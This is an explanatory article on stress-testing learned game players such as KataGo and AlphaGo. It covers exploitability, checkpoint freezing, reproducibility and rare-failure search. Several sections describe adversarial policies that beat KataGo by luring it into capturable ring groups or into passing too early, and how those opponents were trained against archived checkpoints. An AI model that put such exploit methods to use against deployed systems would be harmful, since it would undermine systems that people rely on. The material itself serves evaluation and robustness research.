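# Testing learned game-playing systems for weaknesses, and why training is frozen to do it

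## What does it mean to test a game player that learned its own play?

A learned game player is a program that picks its moves with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them over many games until the program plays well. Such programs exist for Go, chess, poker and many video games, and in several of these they beat the best humans. Testing one means looking for situations in which it plays badly. The weights are the only record of how the program plays, and nobody can read them as instructions, so testers have to find those situations by making it play.

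Much of this work concerns KataGo, an open-source Go program created by David Wu. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) targeted it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because it was the strongest publicly available Go program, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### Written rules and learned rules

Older chess programs judged a position by a formula that a programmer had written. A very simple one gives each side 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then subtracts Black's total from White's. If White has a rook and two pawns against Black's knight and bishop, the formula gives 7 − 6 = +1, a slight edge for White. Anyone who reads the formula can quickly find a fault in it without playing any games. It contains nothing about the kings, so it returns the same +1 when Black is about to give checkmate.

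A program can also learn piece values by playing. It might start with a rook and a knight both worth 1, then adjust the two numbers slightly after each game so that its predictions fit the results better. The side with a rook against a knight wins more often than it loses, so the rook's number rises relative to the knight's, and after enough games the ratio may settle near the textbook 5 to 3 without anyone having entered it. A person can still read this rule because a person decided beforehand that one number stood for rooks and the other for knights.

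A minute's reading won't expose a neural network's weaknesses the way it exposed the piece count. The network passes the whole board through layers of arithmetic, using millions of weights that nobody has assigned a meaning. Lantz, in *go lives*, interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who said of KataGo that people know the mathematics but "we don't know what the weights are doing." If KataGo misjudges some type of position, people find out when such a position comes up and somebody notices the bad move.

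### The rules of Go that matter for testing

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes all its stones off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points normally cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both points at once.

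A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. Programs commonly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip this step. Every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area that touches both colors belongs to nobody. A player who passes before capturing a few hopeless enemy stones inside a large territory can therefore lose a game they were winning.

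Black moves first, so White receives compensation points called komi. Morse puts the fair amount at about 7.5.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, including passing. The value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. (*Policy* by itself means the whole rule for choosing a move in any game situation.) Even without search, the policy head is a strong player. Wang and colleagues put the best KataGo network of the time, used this way, at about the level of a top-100 European player.

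Tree search makes it far stronger. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of likely moves until it reaches a position it has not yet looked at, runs the network there, and carries the resulting estimate back up the line. Each such step is one visit, and the number of visits per move measures how hard the program thinks. In the standard form of the method, the next visit goes to the move *a* with the highest value of

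Q(*a*) + *c* · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + N(*a*))

where Q(*a*) is the average winning chance found so far after that move, P(*a*) is the policy head's probability for it, N(*a*) is the number of visits it has had, N is the total for all moves, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and nine visits have gone to three moves. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6, six visits and an average of 0.45, which gives 0.45 + 0.6 × 3/7, or about 0.71. Move B has a probability of 0.3, two visits and an average of 0.55, which gives 0.85. Move C, at 0.1, one visit and 0.40, gives 0.55. The tenth visit goes to B, although the policy head liked A twice as much. If B keeps its good average it will collect most of the later visits, and the program will play it.

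KataGo learned by playing games against itself (self-play). It ran a search before each move, and training then adjusted the weights so that the policy head's move suggestions matched the search's results more closely and the value head better predicted the actual winner. A search usually finds a better move than the policy head alone, so copying the search improves the policy, and the next searches start from better suggestions. Wang and colleagues calculated that KataGo's networks had by then received the equivalent of more than 15,000 days (about 41 years) of training on a single V100, a data-center chip.

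The player being tested is a network searching with a set number of visits per move, so a test result means little without that number. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network just described, which plays at the level of a good European amateur or professional without search, is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits a move.

### Average strength, failure rate and the worst opponent

Testers may want to know different things about such a player. Ratings and match scores measure average strength, meaning how often the program wins against an ordinary range of opponents. FineArt, another Go program, is very strong on average. Morse says it wins about 90 percent of its casual online games against professionals while giving them a two-stone head start.

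A tester may instead want to know how often the program makes mistakes, whether or not they lose it the game. This requires a set of positions and a standard of correct play. Husna and Müller (2025) gave KataGo endgame puzzles and compared its play with perfect play. Endgames work well for this because testers can work out the right answer exactly when the position is small enough.

Worst-case performance is how well the program does against the opponent or situation that suits it least. It can be very poor even when the other measures look excellent. For example, a program might have a single blind spot that comes up once in 100,000 ordinary games. Its rating will not show this, and a tester who watches 10,000 games has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, but an opponent who knows how to steer play into the blind spot will win every time.

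Wang and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These opponents won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the ring. There were decent reasons to hope that Go programs would not have such weaknesses. A program trained by self-play faces an opponent trying to beat it in every game, which ought to expose the easy exploits and train them away. Mathematicians have also proved that idealized versions of self-play approach a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game of this kind is a strategy no opponent can gain against. Real training differs from those idealized versions, so the proof does not guarantee that it will produce such a strategy.

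### Exploitability

Game theory has a number for the worst case. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write π for the policy under test, π′ for an opponent's policy, u(π′, π) for what the opponent gains per game on average, and *v* for what the opponent would gain if both sides played perfectly. Then

exploitability(π) = max over all π′ of u(π′, π) − *v*

In words, it is how much the best possible opponent gains, beyond the value of the game under perfect play.

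For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is symmetrical, so *v* is 0. A player might choose rock 40 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 30 percent.

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.3 (against scissors) | 0.3 (against paper) | 0 |
| Paper | 0.4 (against rock) | 0.3 (against scissors) | 0.1 |
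| Scissors | 0.3 (against paper) | 0.4 (against rock) | −0.1 |

Paper is the opponent's best move, and mixing moves can't do better than always playing the best one, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. Over a thousand games, the opponent can expect to finish about 100 points ahead. A player who chooses all three moves equally often has an exploitability of 0, and one who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1.

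Against an opponent who chooses at random, all of these players break even on average, including the one who always plays rock. Testers therefore can't distinguish a perfect player from the worst possible one by averaging results over the wrong opponents.

In rock-paper-scissors, a tester can try every answer to find the most an opponent can gain. Go has roughly 10 to the power of 172 possible positions, too many for anyone to compute that maximum. A tester can still find an opponent that does well, and its average gain is a lower bound on exploitability. If the players alternate colors, so that *v* averages out to 0, an opponent that wins 97 percent of its games gains 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 a game. Exploitability is then at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

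### Why losing to a better player is different

In a game as hard as Go, the formula alone barely distinguishes a superb player from one with a serious weakness. No program plays perfectly, and an opponent able to punish every half-point mistake would beat nearly all of them nearly all the time. Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo has weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach. They would also hesitate to call it an attack if someone trained a stronger Go program and beat KataGo with it. They therefore tracked how much computing their opponents used, since otherwise one could "attack" KataGo by training a copy for longer or letting it search deeper.

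Wang and colleagues looked for non-transitivity, a circle of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The opponents they trained defeat KataGo, and KataGo defeats human professionals, yet most amateurs defeat the trained opponents. If playing strength were a single quantity, this could not happen, because anyone who beat KataGo would also beat everyone KataGo beats. General skill cannot explain why the trained opponents defeat KataGo, so the explanation must be something particular to KataGo's play.

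KataGo is so much stronger than an amateur that style or luck can't explain this circle. Among three evenly matched players, either could, and a circle would be no reason to look for a defect. The circle was also surprising because earlier work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger.

Morse's guess about KataGo's general strength is that a perfect player with no advance knowledge of its mistakes would gain at most about 14 points a game against it, the worth of one stone. The best possible opponent in the exploitability formula, by contrast, knows the policy it faces completely and will play objectively poor moves if they work against it.

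### Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean professional ranked first in the world, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and that he did so with a two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described him as the first human to defeat KataGo, which is too broad.

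That handicap explains most of Shin's win. Black put two stones on the board before White's first move, and White's komi was only half a point. Morse values the head start at 18 to 18.5 points, while *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, puts it at about 17. The time limits also favored Shin, who had five hours a game plus 30-second overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to 羊城晚报, had to stop computing whenever Shin was thinking.

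Shin lost the first game after starting a fight in the center, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Shin had a head start of 18.5 points, so KataGo made up about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. It outplayed Shin in both of those games, but not by enough to win. In Morse's reading, Shin gave up some of the 7 points deliberately, a little at a time, to keep the position simple.

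According to Morse, KataGo's settings also held it back. KataGo has a handicap mode that makes it play aggressive moves a weaker opponent will struggle to answer. This mode was trained on games in which one copy of KataGo searches more than the other. The organizers had turned some of this down, and the sponsors have since talked about raising KataGo's settings for a match next year.

Even so, the result beat expectations. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the Yonhap news agency, says that people in the Go world would have counted a single win as a success. The same report gives Shin a 99 percent chance of winning at the start of the third game. If that figure came from a program like KataGo, it forecasts the result if the program played both sides, so it is a poor guide to a human's chances. The record against FineArt is a better guide. At 10 percent a game,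 the rate Morse gives for ordinary professionals, a player would win at least two games out of three about 3 percent of the time. At 30 percent a game, the figure is 22 percent. Shin, who was world number one and had five hours on the clock against a toned-down program, may well have been nearer to 30 percent a game, but three games are too few to tell.

Shin did prepare for this particular opponent, steering the second game into a long, memorized opening sequence that filled a corner and left less room for a comeback. That is ordinary match preparation, and Morse is definite that the ring weakness played no part in either win. The results also fit a single scale of strength, with no circle in who beats whom, because the strongest human had a large head start against a stronger program.

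Kellin Pelrine's games against a KataGo-based bot do not fit such a scale. *Human games*, a collection of game records, shows that Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, won 14 of 15 games against the bot by capturing rings of stones. Pelrine then gave the bot a nine-stone head start and beat it again. A top human with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

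## Why does training have to stop before testing starts?

Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games are good evidence of a weakness only if Pelrine faced the same player each time. This matters less with human opponents, because their play changes slowly, but a program in training can change many times in an hour. Testers therefore stop the training, save the weights in a file (a checkpoint) and test that copy. This frozen system keeps the same weights however many games it plays.

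### The argument for freezing

A test result describes one policy. Wang and colleagues, for example, played one of their trained opponents against a single KataGo network searching with 4,096 visits a move, and the opponent won 1,007 of 1,052 games. If they had swapped the network halfway through, half of those games would be evidence about a different player.

Each training update changes the network's weights, and even a small change can reverse its ranking of two nearly tied moves. Suppose a tester plays 1,000 games against a program while it trains, and the program loses 300 of the first 500 and 50 of the last 500. Its overall loss rate is 35 percent, but it lost 60 percent of the early games and 10 percent of the later ones, so the overall figure doesn't accurately describe either the old version or the one the tester now has.

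A single update changes the system very little, so measurements of average strength usually stay accurate for a while. Findings about narrow weaknesses are less likely to hold, especially if the test games go into the training data. Each loss then pushes the weights away from the moves that led to it, so the test games change the behavior they are meant to measure, most of all in the positions being tested.

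Finding a weakness also takes a long time. Wang and colleagues used up to 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's training did, or at most about 2,100 days on one V100 chip by their figures. If KataGo had kept training during that time, it would have kept changing while the opponent learned to beat it. This would have been close to ordinary self-play, which had left the ring weakness in place.

A fixed target lets the tester repeat a failure and count how often it happens. The 1,007 wins are a win rate of 95.7 percent, with a sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. The tester can also trace the failure by loading the losing position, removing one stone and checking whether the mistake goes away, or by reading the value head's estimate after each move to find where it first went wrong. A fixed target also lets other people check the work. Wang and colleagues give the exact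 name of the network they attacked, b40c256-s11840935168. The first part is its size (40 blocks of layers, 256 channels wide), and the long number is how many training samples it had received, nearly 12 billion.

Freezing also matches how people use these programs. Wang and colleagues assume that the system under attack is fixed because developers commonly finish training a model and then release it with static weights. Someone who downloads KataGo to review their games gets a frozen network. The drawbacks are that an attacker has plenty of time to prepare against a frozen network, and that a test result may no longer hold once training resumes.

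### Reloading the same weights

People use the word *reproducible* for three different things: reloading the same weights, replaying the same game, and retraining from scratch to get the same system. Reloading is easy because a checkpoint is a file of numbers, which computers can copy exactly. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, will confirm that two people have the same file.

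The file can't play Go by itself, though. It needs an engine, the program that runs the network and carries out the search, and KataGo's developers release the two separately. The engine's release notes, the latest of which is *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), show how much can change around an unchanged file. In June 2025 the developers made the engine rescale a network's weights as it loads them, to keep the numbers inside the network from growing so large that the program crashed. The same release had a bug in these weight calculations that completely broke play on Metal, the version for Apple computers, and the developers fixed it the next day. A tester who evaluated that Metal version before the fix would have found a very weak player, even though a checksum would have confirmed that the network file was unchanged.

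### Replaying the same game

Getting the same weights to play the same game twice is harder, partly because some variation is deliberate. Many programs pick at random among their best moves, at least in the opening, so that their games differ. Go programs also often give the network a randomly rotated or mirrored copy of the board, which should make no difference but slightly changes its output. Computers generate these random choices from a starting number called a seed, so a tester can repeat them by reusing the seed.

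Even with a fixed seed, differences in timing can change a program's search. To search faster, a program runs several threads, or streams of calculation, on the same search tree at once. The visit counts and averages in the tree determine where each thread searches next. If thread 1 finishes slightly before thread 2, thread 2 uses the updated numbers and may follow a different line. Which finishes first depends on what else the computer is doing. A time limit in seconds adds more variation because a busy computer completes fewer visits.

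Rounding is the least obvious cause. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. The 16-bit format that KataGo can use for speed cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 and then adding another 1 therefore gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and a single chip can change its order when it processes a different number of positions at once.

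Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect on a language model in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the model the same question 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), then diverged. The server had been grouping requests into batches of varying size, which changed the order in which it added numbers. When they used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. Go engines also process positions from their search threads in batches, so they can have the same problem.

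A tiny difference in rounding matters because search can amplify it. Suppose the formula that decides the next visit scores two moves at 0.8500 and 0.8501. An error of 0.0002 is enough to send the visit to the other move. The program then examines different positions, gets different averages and may play a different move, which changes the rest of the game.

A tester who needs an exact replay can run one thread on one machine, with a fixed seed and a fixed number of visits. This is slow and usually unnecessary. A frozen system that chooses moves partly at random still chooses them with fixed probabilities, so the tester can load the critical position from the game record and run the program on it many times. If the program makes the mistake 30 percent of the time, a single rerun will miss it 70 percent of the time, so one failed replay proves very little. The chance that twenty reruns all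 miss it is less than one in a thousand.

### Retraining from scratch

Retraining usually fails to produce the same system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) provides the classic evidence from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, and includes self-play. The researchers trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same method and settings, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard statistical test found a significant difference between the two averages, even though the method was the same. Researchers at the time often compared methods on five runs or fewer, so some of the improvements they published may have been luck.

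The methods in that study are old, but the reason for the spread still applies. A system that learns by playing produces its own training data, so a slightly different first game leads to slightly different weights, which lead to different games, and so on for millions of games. Two runs can reach the same average strength after seeing quite different positions.

KataGo's training cannot be repeated exactly. Volunteers supply much of the self-play from their own computers, which have different chips and run different versions of the engine. The developers also fix the training code while training continues. KataGo's release notes for 2025 and 2026 list fixes for how the code randomized the loading of data files, for wrong turn numbers in some starting positions, and for a fault in the recorded score data. Someone repeating the run would have to put each bug back for the period when it was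 active, and pay for all of the training again.

A failure found in one checkpoint therefore shows a weakness only in that checkpoint. To show that the training method tends to produce such failures, a tester would need several independently trained networks. Training that many is practical for a small game but rarely for a system of KataGo's size.

### What has to stay fixed besides the weights

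Settings besides the number of visits affect how a network plays. A tester should hold everything in this table fixed, or at least record it.

| What to fix | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|
| Visits per move | More search removes some mistakes, and a limit in seconds buys more visits on a faster computer |
| Search settings and random choice | The program may prefer a different move in the same position |
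| Rules, komi and board size | A won game can become a lost one, or the network may face boards it never trained on |
| Engine version and hand-written rules | The same network can stop making a mistake, or start making one |
| Hardware and number format | Rounding changes, and some bugs affect only one type of chip |
| Results stored from earlier positions | The answer depends on what the tester looked at before |
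| The opponent and its settings | A weakness may seem to vanish because the opponent has become worse at exploiting it |

Hand-written rules can matter as much as the weights. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo's network without search by getting it to pass too early and lose under the Tromp-Taylor rules. When they added a few lines of code that forbid KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, the attack stopped working, although the weights had not changed. The added rule barely affected KataGo's overall strength. Without search, the version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, and at 2,048 visits it won 461.

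KataGo's developers have since changed how the engine handles passing. A release in April 2025 added a search option, on by default when people play or analyze games, that makes the engine properly examine both passing and playing on whenever a pass would end the game, given enough visits. A tester who repeats the passing attack today with the old network and a new engine may get a different result and mistakenly credit better training, even though the network is the same.

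The opponent's settings can affect the result just as much. Against KataGo at 8 visits, the passing attack won 88 percent of its games when it planned its moves by simulating KataGo's search exactly, but 15 percent when it simulated only the bare network. KataGo was the same in both tests, so someone who saw only the second result would badly underestimate the weakness.

Board size is an easier test condition to get right. KataGo's developers warn in their release notes that the default networks play "extremely poorly and nonsensically" on boards well above 25 by 25, and they point users to a network trained for large boards. A tester who finds a failure on a 40-by-40 board therefore learns little about how the same network plays on the usual 19 by 19.

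The version number on a download can be wrong. When the developers released version 1.16.5 in May 2026, a build error meant that some Windows users who downloaded it in the first 12 hours got version 1.16.4 instead. The program displays its own version on request, so that is the number to record.

### Systems that keep learning or remembering

Some systems continue to update their weights while people use them. If a tester beats such a system and it trains on that game, the next game is against a system with different weights. The training may remove the weakness the tester found or replace it with another, so two testers who run the same tests in a different order can get different results.

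Testers usually save a checkpoint and reload it before every test. The results describe the system only at that checkpoint, and they become more out of date with each later update. To study the learning itself, a tester can start many copies from the same checkpoint, give each a planned series of games and compare how they change. This tests the starting weights and the learning procedure together, so both have to stay fixed.

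Stored search results can also change how a system plays during testing, even when its weights are frozen. In October 2025 KataGo's developers added an experimental feature that stores search results and reuses them in related positions. According to the developers, if a user follows a line of play until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, then steps back to the earlier position, KataGo is far more likely to find the move there too. This helps someone studying a game, but it can mislead a tester, who might record a blind spot, explore it, and then return to the original position to confirm it, only for KataGo to play the correct move. The feature is off by default, and a tester who has turned it on should clear the stored results before each trial.

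### KataGo's public archive of checkpoints

KataGo's developers post its networks on a public website, and Wang and colleagues describe the collection as KataGo's entire training history. Old releases of the engine also remain available, so an outsider can download the network that Wang and colleagues attacked, pair it with an engine from that time and check their results without asking permission.

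With a series of checkpoints, someone who has an opponent that exploits KataGo can also run that opponent against networks from early, middle and late in training to see roughly when the weakness appeared or faded. Early networks also provide examples of failures that are too rare in later ones to study. Wang and colleagues used the archive to train their opponents in stages. The one that exploited passing started against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. A new opponent would have lost almost every game to the final network and had little to learn from.

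Because old engines and old networks are both available, an outsider can also separate the effects of software and training. If a new version of KataGo resists an old attack, the outsider can run the old network in the new engine. If the attack still fails, the new software explains the resistance, and if it succeeds, the new weights probably do. Running a new network in an old engine is not always possible, because newer networks may use a file format that older engines can't read.

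### AlphaGo's version in the match against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program made by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. DeepMind very probably used one fixed version throughout the match. In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, a team member says as the team prepares that they have reached the point where they had agreed to "start freezing the code," according to Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a rough machine transcript of the film. Two colleagues then take version 18 to Seoul. A user in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* reported that a developer had said on air, near the start of game 2, that the version would stay the same for the whole match.

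According to notes Irpan (2016) wrote during the match, a reporter asked after Lee won game 4 whether DeepMind had switched to the single-machine version of AlphaGo, which lost about 75 percent of its games to the distributed version that ran on many computers. DeepMind answered that it had used the same distributed version as before. That answer concerns the hardware more than the weights, so it would be weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the other two accounts.

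The team froze AlphaGo for a practical reason. Every further change would have needed another round of tests, and the match date was fixed. In the film, they plan to adopt version 18 only if it proves significantly better. Its first round of tests went wrong, so they have to rerun them all, which puts them a day behind. Their attempts to fix AlphaGo's known weaknesses aren't working either.

The team knew a good deal about those weaknesses. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and then joined as an adviser. He played it morning and afternoon to look for faults, and found what he calls a big weakness. A team member says AlphaGo understood some areas of the game very poorly and could be "completely delusional" in them, treating dead stones as living ones. The team could not predict when it would enter such an area, and shortly before the match they expected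 some of these delusions to remain.

Lee had to look for the program's faults during the match. Irpan writes that Lee reportedly stayed up all night with several other professionals after losing the second game, planning what to try next. They settled on starting a ko fight (a repeated back-and-forth capture), taking an early lead and making the board complicated. Lee tried all three in game 3 and lost. Because the program's version was fixed, what Lee learned from those failures still applied the next day.

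AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game 4. At move 78, Lee played a wedge in the center. Chris Maddison, a contributor to AlphaGo, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the program had given this move a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79. AlphaGo made a series of very bad moves some turns later and resigned after move 180.

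A rough calculation shows why a probability that low could matter. It uses the standard search formula with *c* set to 1, counts an unvisited move as a loss, and assumes that each of Lee's other replies gave him a 30 percent chance of winning. The search then won't try the wedge until 0.0001 × √N exceeds about 0.3, where N is the number of visits to the position, so N has to pass about 9 million. In the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, puts AlphaGo's speed at 10,000 positions a second. At that rate it would need 15 minutes on this position, but in the first game it was taking a little over a minute a move. AlphaGo's real settings differed, so this only gives a sense of scale.

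Irpan finds the common explanation for the later moves convincing. On that account, once AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning fell, its search favored moves that would work only if Lee blundered, and each one that failed made the position worse. But Irpan also doubts that DeepMind will ever establish the cause, because so many network calculations go into each move.

DeepMind had already seen the kind of failure that occurred in Game 4. The game showed that the team could know about a weakness, test for it and still not find the position that would trigger it. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, acknowledged this in a statement carried by beSUCCESS: "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone." Maddison similarly said that win rates against other programs may not reflect a program's strength against a human.

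The match could not show how common such failures were. One loss in five games is consistent with a true loss rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. Because DeepMind had saved version 18, it could narrow that range by replaying the position before move 78 as often as it liked, and Hassabis said the team would investigate the mistakes back in London. Outsiders had only the game record, and Hassabis said after the match that DeepMind had no concrete plans for a public release.

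## How can testers find failures that ordinary play almost never shows?

DeepMind could replay the position before move 78 only because Lee Sedol had already found it. A tester with no such position can use random testing, which means running the frozen system from ordinary starting conditions and waiting for it to fail. This works well when failures are common, but if they are rare, the tester may run out of time before seeing one.

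### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails each trial independently with probability *r*, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is small and *n* is 1/*r*, this is about 37 percent, so a system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average will often get through 1,000 trials without a failure. Showing that a failure rate is below a small number ε therefore takes at least on the order of 1/ε trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which a single crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car is good enough, the company would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles.

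A record of *n* games without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate *r*. The chance of such a record is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when *r* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so 3/*n* is the upper 95 percent confidence bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

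After 50 games without a loss, the upper bound on a program's loss rate is still about 6 percent. A program that loses one game in 100 has a 61 percent chance of getting through 50 games unbeaten, and one that loses one in 20 still has an 8 percent chance. The bound assumes 50 independent games against the mix of opponents the tester cares about. If the program and its opponent both play without randomness, they may repeat the same game 50 times, which counts as only one trial.

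One system that Uesato and colleagues tested, a simulated humanoid robot, fell over about once in 110,000 episodes, where an episode is one run of a task from start to finish. At that rate, the chance of seeing no falls in 300,000 episodes is (1 − 1/110,000) to the power of 300,000, or about 6.5 percent. The robot had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a tester could run more episodes than the developers had used for training and still see no falls.

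Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than seeing one failure. An estimate based on *k* failures is typically off by about 1/√*k* of its value, so reducing the error to 10 percent takes about 100 failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) work this out for a simulated four-legged robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. They would need about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. For the humanoid, seeing 100 failures would take 11 million episodes.

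### Learning from earlier checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a second neural network to predict, from the starting conditions alone, how likely the system is to fail, so that they could avoid spending trials on situations it handles easily. The starting conditions are the shape of the track in their driving simulator and the robot's initial pose in their humanoid simulator. Running the predictor takes almost no computation compared with simulating an episode, so a tester can screen thousands of starting conditions and run the system on only a few.

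The predictor needs to learn from examples of failure, but a reliable system rarely fails. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, the humanoid would fall about three times in 300,000. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the same obstacle for related methods, which must find many failures before they can learn where failures occur.

Earlier checkpoints fail far more often, and developers already have those results because each training episode tests the system as it was at that point. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their predictor on the training log. For each episode, they gave it the starting conditions, whether the system failed, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise was in the system's actions. Training procedures often add such noise to make a system try new things. The researchers excluded the beginning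 of training, when the system fails almost everywhere and its failures are little help in identifying which situations are hard. They used the last 150,000 of roughly 270,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 of roughly 275,000 for the humanoid.

A simplified case shows why old failures can help. Suppose the chance of failure is the product of two numbers, one for the difficulty of the start and one for the weakness of the checkpoint:

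*f*(*x*, checkpoint) = *g*(*x*) × *h*(checkpoint)

Suppose a hairpin bend is 50 times as dangerous as a gentle curve for every checkpoint, and an early checkpoint crashes 1,000 times as often as the final one. The early checkpoint then produces examples of crashes 1,000 times faster, and the factor of 50 learned from them also holds for the final checkpoint. The predictor's estimates of the final checkpoint's crash rates may be far off, but the error multiplies every prediction by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ratios between them, which are all the tester needs.

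Real systems don't factor this neatly. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work if the final system's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions.

### Searching for a first failure

Uesato and colleagues drew a random batch of starts, 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran the system on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. If the system succeeded, they drew a new batch. With a perfect predictor, the quickest way to produce a failure would be to find the most dangerous start of all and run the system on it repeatedly, since other things in the episode vary at random and the same start can succeed once and fail the next time. With an imperfect predictor, the top-scoring start might simply be the predictor's worst mistake.

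The researchers tried this on five separately trained systems in each simulator. In driving, where a failure is any collision with a wall, random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find a first failure, and testing with the predictor took 5. For the humanoid, the medians were 110,000 and 33. Across the five humanoids, the slowest search with the predictor took 56 episodes, while the fastest random search took 60,000. The median computing time for a humanoid search fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

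The batch size mattered much less than having a predictor. With batches a tenth as large, the medians rose to 23 episodes for driving and 173 for the humanoid. Batches ten times as large made the search about twice as fast. Choosing cases with higher scores kept speeding up the search, so the predictor's highest scores were mostly not mistakes.

Both tasks are simulations without an opponent, since the car drives alone and the robot only has to stay standing. Uesato and colleagues did not try the method on Go or chess, where the chance of failure from a given position also depends on who the opponent is.

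### Estimating the failure rate from hand-picked cases

A system that fails on one in ten hand-picked starts may fail only once in 10,000 ordinary ones. Importance sampling is a way to recover the ordinary rate. The tester deliberately runs dangerous starts more often than they would normally occur, then counts each failure for correspondingly less. Write *p*(*x*) for how often a start occurs in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) for how often the tester chooses it. Each result gets the weight *W*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the estimated failure rate over *n* tests is

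estimate = (1/*n*) × sum of *W*(*x*) × *C*

where *C* is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not. If the tester picks a start ten times as often as it naturally occurs, a failure there counts for a tenth. On average the estimate equals the true failure rate, whatever *q* is, as long as the tester gives some chance to every start that can lead to failure.

The choice of *q* does affect how much the estimate varies from one round of testing to the next. Uesato and colleagues proved that the variation is smallest when

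*q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) × √*f*(*x*)

with *f* as the true chance of failure. The variance of one weighted result is the sum of *p*(*x*)²*f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all starts, minus a constant. At the minimum, moving a little testing from one start to another makes no difference, which requires *p*(*x*)²*f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)² to be the same everywhere. Solving this for *q* gives the square root.

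For example, suppose 1 percent of starts are hard, with a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 99 percent are easy, with a failure rate of 1 in a million. The true overall rate is 0.000101, or about 1 in 9,900.

| | Hard starts | Easy starts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary use, *p* | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Chance of failure, *f* | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| √*f* | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| *p* × √*f* | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| Share of tests, *q* | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |
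| Weight of each result, *p*/*q* | 0.0199 | 1.99 |

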